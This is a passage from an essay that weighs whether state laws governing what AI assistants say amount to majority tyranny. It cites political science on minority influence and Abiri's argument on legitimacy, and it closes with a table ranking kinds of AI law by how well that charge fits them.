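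Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of the book, draws the lesson that tyranny by a minority is more likely than tyranny by the majority, because majority rule at least gives everyone an equal vote. The minorities that the political system protects are too often the rich and powerful. AI companies could be an example. One company may have billions of dollars at stake in an AI bill, while each user has little reason to follow it, so the company is far more likely to hire lobbyists.

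Researchers disagree about how much influence such minorities have. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the US government did. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Critics replied in 2017 that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on about 90% of these proposals. When the two groups disagreed, the rich got their way only about 53% of the time. So middle-income Americans usually get what they want, though perhaps only because the rich want it too.

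None of this would reassure the Witness. Rich people can block a tax that most voters want, but their influence doesn't protect her from a majority in the same state that insults her religion. Dahl's own reasoning also gives her complaint some support. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a later essay on the book, argues that Dahl shares Madison's aim of stopping anyone from using power arbitrarily. A majority that fixed every assistant's answers would be using power arbitrarily.

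Levitsky and Ziblatt also think democracies often give minorities too much power. In Thailand, for example, a coalition won 312 of the 500 elected seats in 2023, but 250 senators appointed by the military helped stop it from choosing the prime minister. *When Should the Majority Rule?* argues that majorities should control elections and ordinary legislation, and that only individual liberties and the democratic process should be protected from them.

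Those who think the charge is overstated note that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden put few limits on majorities, and that Freedom House, which rates political freedom, gave each of them at least 97 points out of 100 in 2024. The United States, which has many more limits, fell from 94 points in 2010 to 83 in 2024. The five countries show that a democracy can do without most of the American limits, but they are all rich and have strong civil liberties, so they can't prove that majorities are safe everywhere.

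However, Levitsky and Ziblatt's list of protected liberties includes religious practice, what universities teach and which books people read. What an AI assistant may tell an adult in private is very close to these. Under their argument, the majority could therefore decide most AI laws, but probably not the rule about blood transfusions.

Levitsky and Ziblatt also warn about "manufactured majorities". In 2014, India's Bharatiya Janata Party won a dominant majority in parliament with 31% of the vote. If a legislature elected this way required the abortion statement, most voters might agree with the user who objected. She would then need fairer elections as well as protection for minorities.

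### The alternative to a public choice

If legislatures leave contested questions alone, assistants will still answer them, and companies will choose how. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that this is a problem even when the companies choose well. He defines legitimacy as people's belief that those who hold power over them hold it rightfully. A safe and accurate model doesn't earn that belief for its developer. Meta, for instance, created an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about posts and publishes reasons. Abiri thinks the board can make those decisions fairer but doesn't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

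He proposes that public bodies write the rules for AI systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal decisions. They would adopt the rules openly, publish their reasons and revise the rules on a schedule. Anyone affected by a decision could ask for an impartial review by a fixed deadline, which would give users some of the protection that Swiss applicants gained.

The weakness of this argument is that people can believe a rule is rightful when it isn't. Abiri himself cites a study in which legal form alone made Chinese respondents more willing to accept government policies, including online censorship. The majority might also accept a rule that the Witness has good reason to reject. Besides public authorship, Abiri requires credible representation and real review, and warns that without them the process is only a ceremony.

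Abiri's argument gives legislatures a good claim to set general rules, such as requiring an assistant to tell users when a law has shaped its answer, but it doesn't show that a state needs an official answer on abortion.

### A charge that anyone can make

Each side of the abortion debate can accuse the other of majority tyranny. People with privileges to protect have often made the same charge. Calhoun used it to defend slavery. In 1867 the British MP Robert Lowe warned that giving more people the vote would sacrifice England's institutions to "revolutionary passion". When the House of Lords was about to lose its veto in 1911, Lord Lansdowne predicted that the Crown, the Church and political liberty would no longer be safe from the majority, but Britain still has all three.

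AI companies have an obvious reason to join in, as xAI did in its suit against Colorado, since "tyranny" sounds worse than "compliance costs".

But self-interested people can be right. The Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag wanted to protect themselves, and they had a good case. A better response to the charge is to ask which outvoted people the law wrongs, and how. A company that only has to pay for testing can't answer that, though it may have a separate free speech claim.

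There is still reason to worry about majorities, even though most existing AI laws are harmless. A rule can start small and grow. Once companies can add a required notice to every conversation in a state, legislators can require a second sentence at little extra cost. Vague terms such as "sexually explicit" let a rule grow without another vote. Of the ten live chatbot bills that Gluck and Fryc analysed in March 2026, nine relied at least partly on the state attorney general for enforcement. Most states elect their attorney general, who may want to please the majority.

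Most small rules don't lead to broader ones, and fear of what might come next would rule out almost any regulation. A more useful test is whether a law lets officials judge disputed answers. A duty of "truth-seeking" does, unlike a duty to say "you are talking to a machine."

Legislators can also influence companies without passing a law. Lewis describes a similar effect with ballot initiatives, where the threat of a popular vote can lead a legislature to pass a milder version of the measure first. An AI company might change how its model answers questions about abortion because a committee chair has threatened a bill. Opponents would then have no statute to challenge in court, and a researcher who counted laws would miss the change.

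Finally, some people may never know they have lost out. A rejected Swiss applicant knew about the rejection and could appeal, but the woman with the dying father may not notice that an option is missing. So if a law that hid options drew few complaints, that would be poor evidence that it did no harm.

### Which AI laws the charge fits

The table ranks kinds of AI law from those the charge fits worst to those it fits best.

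| Kind of law | How well the charge fits | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, published summaries and appeals to a human | Hardly at all | The law leaves the answers open |
| Bans on specific injuries, such as fake nudes | Hardly at all | Almost nobody's moral outlook requires the banned act |
| Discrimination rules for loans and jobs | Poorly | The law may take a disputed view of fairness, but it doesn't affect private reasoning |
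| Rules for the state's own assistants | Partly | Other assistants remain available, though pupils and some employees may have no choice |
| Vague limits on what minors may read | Partly | Officials can enforce the majority's morals, mainly against teenagers |
| A duty to present several views | Partly | Users hear more than one side, but the majority may choose the sides |
| A labelled official statement, with other answers allowed | Fairly well | The state promotes one side, but users can see this and read on |
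| A duty of "truth" or "neutrality" for private assistants | Well | Officials can settle contested questions, and users may not notice |
| One required answer from every private assistant | Very well | Switching assistants doesn't help |
| A rule that disparages a small group's beliefs, or secretly hides an option | Very well | The group has few allies, or users don't know what they have lost |

The details of a law can change its place in the table. A labelled statement about abortion, for example, moves up if users can turn it off.

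A duty of neutrality is more worrying than a labelled statement, even though it sounds fairer, because its effects are harder to notice. The charge of majority tyranny only partly fits Idaho's bill, because the bill covers only the state's own tools. It would fit well if the same duty applied to every assistant sold in the state.
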